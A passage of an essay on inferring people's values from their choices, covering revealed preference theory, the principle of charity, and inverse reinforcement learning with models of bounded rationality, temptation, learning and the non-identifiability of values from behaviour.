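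Choosing cake is evidence of valuing cake exactly when the error rates of people who value cake and people who value fruit add up to less than 1. Mistakes that mostly favor one option therefore don't always destroy the evidence. If people who value cake choose wrongly 5% of the time and people who value fruit do so 60% of the time, choosing cake is evidence for valuing cake by only about 1.6 to 1, but choosing fruit is evidence for valuing fruit by 8 to 1.

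This condition also shows that "people are mostly not mistaken" is too weak a premise. The argument needs people with different values to choose differently, which a high overall success rate doesn't guarantee. Suppose 90 of a canteen's 100 customers value cake and always take it, while the other ten value fruit but always give in and take cake. Nine choices in ten are correct, but because everybody takes cake, seeing a customer take it is no evidence about what that customer values. An observer who always guesses "cake" will be right 90% of the time, but she would be right just as often without watching.

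The second half of premise 3 covers a case where people choose wrongly most of the time, but their choices are still evidence of what they value. If there are ten desserts, and each person takes the one she values most only 20% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, each wrong dessert gets about 8.9% of her choices. Taking a dessert therefore favours the hypothesis that she values it most over the hypothesis that she values some other particular dessert most, by 2.25 to 1. With only two options, every mistake falls on the same wrong option. If mistakes are equally likely whichever option she values most, her choice is evidence that she values what she chose only if she is mistaken less than half the time.

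Even a suspicion of temptation can greatly weaken the evidence from choices. Suppose the observer is 90% confident that people who value fruit take cake 20% of the time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 80%. The ten lunches that favored valuing cake by 4,096 to 1 now favor it by just under 10 to 1. More lunches in the same proportions can't raise the ratio above 10 to 1, because temptation would explain the record as well as valuing cake does. Past a certain point, the observer gains far more from learning about temptation than from watching another year of lunches.

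The likelihoods also depend on what else was on offer. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* gives the example of a friend who saw a comedy today, and notes that whether we can infer that he likes comedies in general depends on what else was playing. If the only alternative was a horror film he was bound to hate, he would probably have seen the comedy whether or not he liked comedies.

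### Why people might be mostly right

Donald Davidson argued, in papers from the 1970s onwards, that anyone who interprets other people has to assume that they are mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Suppose a linguist is living among people whose language nobody has translated, and she notices that they utter a certain sentence whenever it rains. She can translate it as "it's raining" only by assuming that they usually notice the weather and say what they think. If she supposed that they might be wrong about almost everything, she would have no reason to prefer one translation to another. Davidson thought this applied to desires as well, because ascribing beliefs and desires to people means finding a largely rational pattern in what they do.

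Daniel Dennett reached a similar position by asking how people predict one another. On his account, we take an "intentional stance", which means we treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act on those beliefs and desires. Economists do much the same, according to *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012). For example, they explain why Franz went to Starbucks by assuming that he was rational, wanted coffee, and believed Starbucks had some.

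Charity does give a reason to reject β = −1 as a description of everything the woman does. If, in every part of her life, she chose the opposite of what she supposedly valued, nobody would have grounds for saying that she valued it. But charity applies to a person's outlook as a whole, and most of that outlook consists of mundane judgments. She is right that cake is edible, that the tray is hers and that the canteen shuts at two. An interpreter can credit her with thousands of correct judgments like these and still find that she chooses the wrong dessert every day.

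Interpreting someone's values charitably can mean attributing a false belief to them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste. An interpreter can assume that Sam's beliefs are true and conclude that he wanted to eat a spoonful of wasabi, or assume that his desires are sensible and conclude that he mistook the paste for avocado. Nearly everyone would choose the second interpretation, which was correct.

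Stephen Stich made a related point against Dennett in 1981, using the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. People easily understand that the boy has made a mistake, and they can predict that he will be embarrassed when someone points it out. We can interpret people even when they make many errors, so the fact that we can interpret them doesn't show that their errors are rare. It would also be circular for an analyst to assume that people are rational in order to work out what they value, and then cite the good fit between their values and their choices as evidence that they are rational.

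Another defence of premise 3 appeals to people's success in familiar tasks. People catch trains, cook dinner and drive to work safely, and they are good at anticipating one another. For example, de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. If people constantly acted against their values, they would presumably be harder to predict and worse at everyday tasks.

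This evidence is good, but it comes from cases where we can check the answer. A taxi driver's destination is known before the journey starts, so an observer can count the wrong turns. Nobody can count the woman's lapses in the canteen in the same way, because there is no independent record of what she values. Familiar tasks also tend to give quick feedback. Someone who takes the wrong road finds out within minutes, but someone who saves too little for retirement may find out at seventy, having had no chance to practise.

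Success is also compatible with small errors that consistently go in the same direction. A person can get to work on time for forty years while regularly eating more cake than she wants to. Her colleagues may predict this perfectly because they know she always gives in, so being predictable doesn't show that she chooses correctly. De Font-Reaulx infers the cousin's preference about the scorpion from other things he assumes the cousin values, such as health, rather than from observed choices. So the defence is strongest for high-stakes choices with obvious outcomes, where an observer could have guessed the person's values without watching them choose.

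### Whether choices express judgments

On many days the woman may not judge anything. She takes her usual tray while thinking about something else. Defenders of premise 2 can say that a habit expresses a standing judgment, because she would stop if she noticed a reason to. Beck describes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma that helps to test this reply. Someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, but tea on the day of an important meeting because she wants steady nerves. Thoma argues that on the ordinary day the drinker need not have formed any attitude as detailed as "coffee when there is no meeting, tea when there is". On the day of the meeting, something would have reminded her about her nerves.

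If Thoma is right, a habitual choice may still respond to the person's values, but only as long as the reminders work. Someone whose doctor has warned her about sugar may keep taking cake because nothing at the counter reminds her of the warning. Habit also weakens the evidence from repeated choices. The odds in the table are multiplied from one lunch to the next, which is valid only if her choices are independent of each other given her values. If she decided once in January and has repeated that choice since, ten cakes in a row reflect one decision, and the odds are 4 to 1 rather than a million to 1.

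Coercion threatens premise 2 less than it seems to. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger expresses the judgment that losing the wallet is better than being shot. An analyst who left out the gun would wrongly infer that he likes giving wallets away. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economists' model of choice, quotes Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description of an option include "everything that matters to the agent". If the description includes the gun, the analyst can infer the man's actual judgment. In ordinary life, the pressure on a person can be harder to see. The woman may take fruit because her manager is standing behind her in the queue, and the canteen's sales data would not show it.

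Amartya Sen noted that people who have had few opportunities may gradually come to want less, because they have reconciled themselves to what they can get. Their choices express their judgments quite faithfully, but those judgments may be wrong, even by standards they would accept if they had more to hope for.

Because people can have false beliefs, the premise has to be that choices express judgments about the options *as the chooser sees them*. The same chapter points out that someone can prefer an available option but choose another because she doesn't know the first is there. If the woman wrongly thinks the fruit has run out, she will take cake however much she prefers fruit. An analyst therefore has to know what she believes before learning anything about what she values. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna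 and think that the can contains it. If the analyst already has 99 to 1 evidence that Ben hates anchovies, and counts his choice as 4 to 1 evidence against that, the odds are still about 25 to 1 that he picked up the wrong can.

Beliefs also matter when nobody has made a mistake, because people choose many things only as means. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she expects it to keep her from getting flu. A simple IRL program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. On his account, the value of the vaccination to her is how much she believes it raises the expected value of what follows. If flu is worth −100 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6. If she came to think the vaccine useless, being vaccinated would be worth 0 and she would not do it, though she would dislike flu as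 much as before.

### If choice and preference are the same thing

Some economists avoid all these difficulties by denying that there is anything beyond the choice itself to infer. Samuelson's programme set out to remove utility from the theory of demand, because many economists at the time thought it could not be measured. Beck separates that programme from two claims that people also call revealed preference theory. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that preferences *are* patterns of choice. On this second view, saying that the woman prefers cake to fruit just means that she takes cake when fruit is available.

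Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) is the best-known recent defence of the position. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer held that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, that the theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and that it should ideally describe people as maximising something. On this view, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, so the analysts who assume β = 1 and β = −1 would have nothing to disagree about.

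The constitutive view rules out mistaken choices. If preferring cake consists in taking it, the woman cannot take cake while preferring fruit. Nielsen, whose experiments with Rehbeck let people reconsider their own choices, told Caltech that economists rely on the principle "I choose what I prefer". She added that if someone picks apples over oranges, telling her she really likes oranges more "sounds crazy". On the constitutive view, that claim would be a contradiction. If choices are only evidence of preference, the claim may be true, and we can ask how probable it is.

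The constitutive view removes a risky step of inference, and Thoma argues that it lets economists stay neutral about psychology and apply their models to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that economists can have most of these benefits by treating a preference as whatever inner state plays a certain causal role, without saying how the brain realises it. Beck's reply seems right. The safer inference is also of little use if it yields wrong predictions, and anyone who credits Sam with a preference for spoonfuls of wasabi will wrongly predict what he does next time.

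Sen's criticism in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* applies even when people's beliefs are true. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If choosing and preferring were the same thing, the second boy would be right. But Sen thought that people often act from commitment, choosing what they expect to be worse for themselves because they think they should. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, without making a mistake or liking small apples better.

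Daniel Hausman raises a more general objection in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommends abandoning it. He thinks its defenders confused the reasonable demand that economists be able to test their theories with a demand that they stop referring to subjective states. Suppose Ann is playing a game in which she can take £10 or pass the move to Bob, who can give her £100 or nothing. She takes the £10 because she doesn't trust him. She prefers £100 to £10, but her choice doesn't reveal this because it depends on her belief about what Bob would do. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as whether a hurricane hits Puerto Rico.

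Beck reports another objection, that preferences can't explain choices if preferences are just choices. "She took the cake because she preferred it" would mean that she took the cake because she took it. Dietrich and List add that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about the people who used the pots.

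An economist can still define "preference" as a pattern of choice and use the word consistently, but she should not then treat satisfying such preferences as obviously good for people, because the definition has removed the reason for thinking so. Critics have found a similar mistake in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often take rational choice theory for granted, including the assumption that preferences adequately represent values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism to chatbots, which developers train on people's ratings of their answers. The criticism applies to the assumption that people value whatever they choose, but it applies less well to IRL, since Bayesian versions already treat choice as fallible evidence.

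### From what people do to what ought to be done

Even a perfect inference from choices to values may look like an illegitimate step from "is" to "ought". In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) object to teaching machines values by having them imitate people. They compare this to arguing that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. Purely factual premises cannot support an ethical conclusion. They also discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method would produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

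Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate the point about IRL with a simulated shop. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and being caught stealing it carries a penalty of 100. Buying it nets 30, so stealing has a higher expected value whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. A program that performed IRL on a shopper with these payoffs would learn to shoplift.

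The reply is that the inference concerns what a person values, not what is valuable. De Font-Reaulx says that he takes values to be psychological facts. "She takes cake, so she probably values cake" infers one fact about her from another, as a doctor infers an infection from a cough. In the simulated shop, the inference is correct. The shopper does want the trinket and does not care about stealing, and a detective could find that useful to know. The harm comes from a machine adopting the values it has inferred, which is a separate decision.

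Kim and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They allow that adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but they think the premise is false. They argue that people cheat a little, that machines that copied them would cheat too, and that people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. This is a convincing objection to machines that copy people's conduct. It is weaker against a machine that learns people's values in order to help them, since some people who cheat may be violating their own standards. But some won't be, and in those cases the objection stands. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sadists, and that its moral record gives little reason to assume that serving human preferences would prevent catastrophe. They think the right target may depend on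 how much the system can affect. A personal assistant that can affect only its user might reasonably serve that user's preferences, while a system that could shape the whole future should not be subject to any one person's whims.

The reply is also less secure if the standard for mistakes is what the woman would care about after ideal reflection, because choosing the process of reflection is partly a judgment about how she *ought* to think. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a case of this kind, in which a man values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. Even if a machine could identify both his preference and his error with certainty, its designers would still have to decide whether it should bring him cigarettes.

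## How bounded rationality changes what a choice shows

Choices are good evidence of values if people's mistakes aren't biased in one direction, but many are. Bounded rationality, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, is choice by an agent with limited time, memory or information, and by extension limited self-control. These limits tend to bias people's mistakes in a particular direction. For example, a tired shopper overlooks the cheap brand on the bottom shelf far more often than the expensive one at eye level.

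To allow for such errors, an analyst needs a mistake model, which is an assumption about how, and how often, a person's choices depart from the choices that would best serve her values. Standard IRL already has one, the Boltzmann formula, which treats every departure as random and serious errors as less frequent than minor ones.

### Random and systematic error

Random error matters less as the data grow. Suppose the woman in the canteen values cake more than fruit but picks fruit by mistake one day in five. With β = 1, an analyst who has seen 100 lunches will estimate the gap in value at about 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. After 10,000 lunches, the standard error falls to 0.025.

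Suppose that she values fruit more, by 0.5, but that seeing the cake at the counter adds 1.89 to its pull. Her choices follow the net difference of 1.39 in favour of cake, so she still takes cake on 80% of days. The standard error shrinks as fast as before, but the estimate settles on the wrong number. After 10,000 lunches the analyst will be practically certain of a preference that she doesn't have.

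Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that human errors are more systematic than the usual noise term allows. People hold false beliefs for years, plan badly and give in to the same temptations. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option she prefers, an analyst who models her failures as noise may conclude that she doesn't prefer it. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

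Whether an error looks random also depends on what the analyst records. If the woman gives in to the cake only on days when she has skipped breakfast, her lapses look random in the canteen's data, but anyone who knows when she skipped breakfast can see the pattern.

### False beliefs about how the world works

Someone who acts on a false belief will make the same error every time until she finds out the belief is false. She may be wrong about what is on offer, for example if she thinks the fruit has run out, or about what an action will lead to.

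Suppose a man wants his living room at 20 degrees and wrongly thinks that a higher thermostat setting heats the room faster. He comes home to a cold house and sets the thermostat to 28. An analyst who assumes he understands thermostats will infer that he likes the room at 28 degrees. When the room reaches 20 he turns the thermostat down, and the analyst must attribute this to noise or a change in preference. If the analyst accounts for the false belief, a constant preference for 20 degrees explains both actions.

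*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies IRL to agents who act on their own beliefs about what their actions will do. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares many such methods and classes this one as suited to agents of this kind who see their situation fully and choose with some randomness.

The analyst needs to see both of the man's actions to infer which temperature he likes. If the man falls asleep before the room warms up, the record will fit two explanations equally well. He may like 28 degrees and have true beliefs, or he may like 20 degrees and have false ones.

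### Plans that stop short

A person with true beliefs may still fail to work out what follows from them. For example, a man fries his last four eggs for breakfast, then starts making a soufflé for guests that evening and finds he has no eggs. He knew in the morning that guests were coming and that soufflés need eggs, but he wasn't thinking that far ahead.

In IRL, a planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any errors the agent makes. The standard planner looks ahead through all the consequences, so it would fry the eggs only if breakfast were worth more to the man than the soufflé. An analyst who assumes this planner will infer that he didn't much care about the soufflé, and will have to treat his buttering the dish as noise. If the analyst assumes a planner that looks only an hour or two ahead, the breakfast shows that he likes fried eggs but not how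 much he values the soufflé. The buttered dish is then good evidence that he wanted to make one.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, presents a method for inferring the goals of agents with a limited budget for planning. Earlier work, they say, modelled agents as noisily rational and ignored the difficulty of planning itself. Their simulated agents search for a plan, carry out some of it, and search again. Each hypothesis about an agent's goal is a program that plans in this way, and the algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, updates the probability of each goal as the agent acts. To save computation, it extends the hypothetical plans only when a new observation arrives. Because these programs can run into dead ends as people do, the method can infer goals from backtracking and even from irreversible failures.

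This is an advantage over treating failure as noise, since a failed attempt often shows clearly what somebody wanted. But it only helps if the person makes an attempt. If the man had forgotten about his guests altogether, his breakfast would look the same, and there would be no buttered dish to correct the impression it gave.

### Discounting that reverses a preference

People with accurate beliefs and enough time to think still put off going to the dentist. A common model of such behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by a fraction such as 1/(1 + t). Suppose a woman can have 6 units of reward at time 2 or 10 units at time 3. At time 0, the smaller reward is worth 2 to her and the larger is worth 2.5. At time 1, they are worth 3 and about 3.3. At time 2, they are worth 6 and 5, so she now prefers the smaller reward.

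| Judged from | 6 units at time 2 | 10 units at time 3 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | the 10 |
| Time 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 | the 10 |
| Time 2 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | the 6 |

She intends to wait for the larger reward, but stops intending to wait once the smaller one is in front of her. The rewards have not changed, and she has learned nothing new.

Standard IRL uses exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If an agent can have 6 at time 2 or 10 at time 3, it compares 6γ² with 10γ³ at time 0, and 6 with 10γ at time 2. The second comparison is the first divided by γ², so the agent prefers the same reward at both times: the 10 if γ is above 0.6 and the 6 if it is below. Evans and colleagues note in the slides for their paper that any discounting that isn't exponential implies inconsistency over time.

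The conclusions of an analyst with a consistent model depend on which of the woman's choices the data contain. If they contain only the choice at time 2, the analyst may infer that γ is below 0.6 and that she is very impatient about everything. An analyst who has fixed γ at 0.9 beforehand will infer that the later reward is worth less than 6.67 to her (6/0.9), when it is really worth 10. Observing the same choice a thousand times won't correct either mistake, because she will take the 6 every time. If the data also show that she booked the larger reward at time 0, no value of γ fits both actions, and the analyst has to treat one of them as noise.

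This analysis assumes that the undiscounted amounts, 10 and 6, represent what she values, which makes taking the 6 a lapse. Evans and colleagues assume this too. The assumption is natural for smoking and dentist visits, but her choices would look the same if she endorsed the preference she has at time 2.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Economists call inconsistent people naive if they don't foresee the lapse and sophisticated if they do. At time 0, a naive agent wrongly expects to wait for the 10. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will take the 6, so at time 0 she would give up as much as 0.5 units, the difference between 2.5 and 2, to bind herself to wait. A consistent discounter would never give up anything to lose an option, so a model of consistent choice cannot explain this choice well.

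Evans and colleagues put both types into a model of planning. The agent values an action a, which lies d steps ahead in her plan, at

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the undiscounted reward, k sets the strength of discounting, s′ is the next state, and a′ is what she expects to do there. When she acts, d is 0, and she picks actions by the Boltzmann formula. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if her future self will weigh things as she does now. A sophisticated agent sets the delay back to 0, which is how she really will choose when she gets there.

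In the next test of the model, people walk to lunch across a small grid. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. A consistent planner who wanted the café would have kept going, and one who wanted a doughnut would have gone to an identical branch nearer the starting point. A naive planner who prefers the café would walk as Alice did. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

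From Alice's walk, the program infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed there, but not so much more that she could have resisted them. Her lapse therefore gives some idea of how strong her preference is, as well as its direction. Beth's detour does too, because it is most probable if the value of the café and the strength of her discounting are in balance. If she loved the café enough, she could have walked safely past the doughnuts.

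To judge whether such inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people each saw one of the two walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen her make two trips suggesting that she liked the café best. They rated four explanations, taken from the most common ones in a pilot study. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

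The second experiment left out the earlier trips and the assurance that the walker knew what was open. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They now favoured false beliefs (he didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop) and preferences (he likes the second one better) over temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations.

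In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker on three occasions, ending up twice at the doughnut shop and once, by the long route, at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants judged that she did. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated her trip to the café as noise.

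This is modest support for the model. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The walkers were also fictional, so nobody could check who was right about them. Agreement shows that the model's reasoning roughly resembles people's, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgment. The difference between the first two experiments may be the more useful result. People readily explained a detour by temptation when they had separate evidence of what the walker liked, but much less readily when they had only the detour.

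### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that a person follows one policy throughout the data. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) point out that people often change their behaviour over time. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot gets quicker at it, a listener may not know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it, and a person labelling images may misunderstand the instructions at first.

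An analyst who ignores learning will mistake a lack of knowledge for a preference. A courier who is new to a city may use the ring road for a month because she knows no other route. If the analyst pools her choices from that month with those from the following year, when she knows other routes, the courier will seem to have a mild preference for ring roads.

Giles and Chan used simulations to measure how much inference suffers when a program is wrong about whether the demonstrator is still learning. Their demonstrators learned by trial and error to cross a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two reward squares. Each of the 25 possible reward functions started with a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, a program that assumed the learner had a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. It did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice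 of letting people practise before recording them. A program that assumed an experienced demonstrator was still learning did about as badly.

The learning model needn't be exact. In one test, Giles and Chan varied a setting that controls how the learner uses the rewards that follow an action. When the learner's actual setting was 0.5, the program gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed setting between 0 and 0.8. It is encouraging that an analyst can get most of the benefit from a rough model of learning, but the learners in these experiments were simulated, and real people may not learn by any of the three rules tested.

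### Different limits, same behaviour

An analyst may know that a person is biased without knowing how. Jarrett and colleagues show why this matters with a simulated doctor, who at each step can order another test or declare the patient ill or healthy. Each test loses her 1 point, a right diagnosis earns 10, and a wrong one loses 36. Half the patients are ill and the tests are right 70% of the time, so illness is about 84% likely if the first two results are positive and about 93% likely if the first three are. With these payoffs, an unbiased doctor who has seen two positive results waits for a third before declaring the patient ill.

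Jarrett and colleagues simulated two doctors who stop after the second test. The first overreacts to test results and so is surer than she should be, while the second reads them correctly but settles for less certainty. Ordinary Bayesian IRL attributed both doctors' haste to a lack of concern about errors. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis was 2.70 times as bad as a right one was good for the first doctor, and 2.60 times for the second, with margins of about 0.3. The true figure was 3.60 for both. The method therefore got both doctors' values wrong and couldn't distinguish between the two doctors.

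Jarrett and colleagues propose an alternative, inverse bounded rational control, which has separate settings for how closely actions follow value, how optimistic the agent's beliefs about the world are, and how readily those beliefs adapt to surprises. It correctly distinguished the two doctors. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers supplied the true costs of misdiagnosis and used it to infer only the biases. They acknowledge this and say that an analyst always has to specify something from outside the behaviour. They think this is often practical in medicine, since an investigator can state what a wrong diagnosis costs on average.

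Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to clinicians' decisions about 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. In the resulting model, the clinicians were much less optimistic about patients over 75, women, and carriers of a risk gene than about patients in general. Jarrett and colleagues call such findings "as-if" interpretations and make no claim about how clinicians actually think. This caution is justified because they set the rewards themselves, subtracting 1 for each brain scan and adding 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. If clinicians think certainty matters more for older patients, that difference in values could appear in the model as a difference in optimism.

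### When a known limit helps

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues report that some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better estimates of the reward than rational behaviour did in each of their three simulated environments. They had expected inference from an irrational chooser to be at best as good as inference from a rational one. They also prove that some irrationalities can be arbitrarily more informative than rational choice, as measured by mutual information, which is how much the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward.

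Their intuitive example is short-sightedness, and the hyperbolic weights used above show how it works. A woman can eat a biscuit now or wait for a dinner worth 10 at time 3. The analyst wants to know whether the biscuit is worth 1 or 3 to her. A perfectly patient person would wait in both cases, so the analyst would learn nothing from her choice. A hyperbolic discounter values the dinner at 2.5 now, so she waits if the biscuit is worth 1 and eats it if it is worth 3.

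The benefit depends on the analyst modelling the departure from rationality correctly. If he assumes the woman is patient and sees her eat the biscuit, he will conclude that it is worth more than 10 to her. Chan and colleagues still find their result encouraging, because they think learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational.

Ignorance can help in a similar way. Giles and Chan imagine two actions, one yielding an apple and the other a banana, with some chance that the outcomes are swapped. If that chance is 50%, the two actions are equivalent, and somebody who knows this will choose between them at random whichever fruit she likes. A beginner doesn't know this. Her first choice is also uninformative, but if she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably prefers bananas. Her second choice is evidence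 of her taste even though it rests on a false impression of what the actions do. In the larger grid, learners were more informative than experienced demonstrators when choices were noisy, and less informative when choices followed value closely.

A chooser's uncertainty can also help reveal her values, even when she makes no error. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from missing a real one. The doctor minimises her expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every case were obvious, she would treat the ill and send the rest home for any c between 0 and 1, so her decisions would not reveal how she weighs unnecessary treatment against a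 missed heart attack. Her decisions in doubtful cases do, because they depend on where her threshold lies.

Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions an analyst needs. To find c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions will locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With no doubtful cases p is 0, and no number is enough.

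The same reasoning applies to a doctor who doesn't use all the information she has. Suppose she considers only blood pressure and heart rate, which put a patient's risk at 10%, ignores a heart trace that raises it to 90%, and doesn't treat him. An analyst who assumes she used the trace must infer that c is above 0.9, meaning she considers a needless treatment more than nine times as bad as a missed heart attack. An analyst who knows what she looked at infers only that c is above 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell show that this analyst can learn her threshold from about as many decisions as if she had used all the information.

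If the analyst doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, he can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions he needs grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The result also requires that she make the best use of the data she looks at. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the analyst knows only that her decision rule is close to the best one, even unlimited data may not identify c. Knowing precisely how she makes a large error can therefore be more useful than knowing only that her errors are small. They also assume that the analyst knows how cases and outcomes are distributed and that the doctor minimises expected loss, which real doctors may not do.

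### Whether the best use of limited thought is a mistake

In some of these cases it isn't clear that anyone has made a mistake. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that another electricity tariff would save her £40 this year, and otherwise nothing. Her expected saving is £20, but comparing tariffs would take two hours of her time, worth £30 to her. She keeps her current tariff without looking, although the cheaper one did exist.

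Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, assesses a way of deciding by how well it serves the agent after accounting for the time and computation it takes. By that standard she did nothing wrong, even though the other tariff was better by her own values. The mistake view of correctness can accommodate both verdicts because she made two judgments. She was right, on what she knew, that comparing tariffs wasn't worth two hours, but her judgment that she should stay with her supplier was an innocent mistake.

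An analyst who includes the cost of thinking will conclude only that the customer expected to gain less than £30 by looking. Leaving that cost out would lead the analyst to conclude that she would pay at least £40 a year to keep her present supplier. The difference matters in practice if someone builds a machine to help her, because a machine that can compare tariffs in a second should offer her the cheaper one instead of copying her choice.

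On some accounts, even the random part of choice is sensible, because it comes from saving effort. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Matějka and McKay (2015) in which an agent first decides how much to learn about her options, given the attention this takes, and then chooses. If she learns the best amount, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Some of the fruit days in the canteen might then come from a reasonable decision not to study the counter. The model covers a single decision, and Rawat and Rust note that a version for sequences of decisions would have to track how her beliefs change as she learns.

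The agents in Jarrett and colleagues' model are also resource-rational, meaning they get as much reward as they can within limits on how much information they can process. One limit restricts departures from a default policy, such as a clinical guideline. The resulting choice rule multiplies each option's Boltzmann weight by its default probability. If the woman's default in the canteen is to take cake on 80% of days, out of habit, the observed 80:20 split implies no difference in value between cake and fruit.

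The approach can explain away too many choices. If an analyst assumes that thinking takes enough effort, almost any choice is the best use of limited thought, and then no choice could be evidence against a claim about a person's values. The same problem arises if preferring something is defined as choosing it. The analyst therefore needs evidence of how much effort thinking took that doesn't come from the choice, such as how long the person took to decide, or whether they switch when someone gives them the comparison.

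Temptation is harder to explain as a result of limited thinking. The woman with the electricity bill would have switched if thinking had taken no effort, but Alice already knows that she would rather eat at the café. More time to think outside the doughnut shop might only make her more likely to go in.

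## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

In the studies described so far, the analyst specified either the form of the person's mistakes or the rewards in advance. Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so it would be better to learn a person's mistakes and values from the same record of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, however long the record is. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

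### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into her policy π, so p(R) = π. The analyst has to find p and R from π. To make his task as easy as possible, they assume that he knows the environment and the entire policy, including what she would do in situations that haven't come up. He would therefore learn nothing from observing more of her choices.

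Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs that policy whatever the reward is, which proves the theorem. They add that any planner capable of producing the policy will produce it from some reward function. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never produce the behaviour.

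The theorem covers people who always do the same thing in the same situation, so suppose the woman in the canteen always takes cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday, which is still cake on 80% of days. A friend might say she values fruit more all week but gives in to cake every day except Friday. Three other explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit her lunches just as well.

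| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact takes that day, 0 for the other lunch | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Indifferent: takes cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
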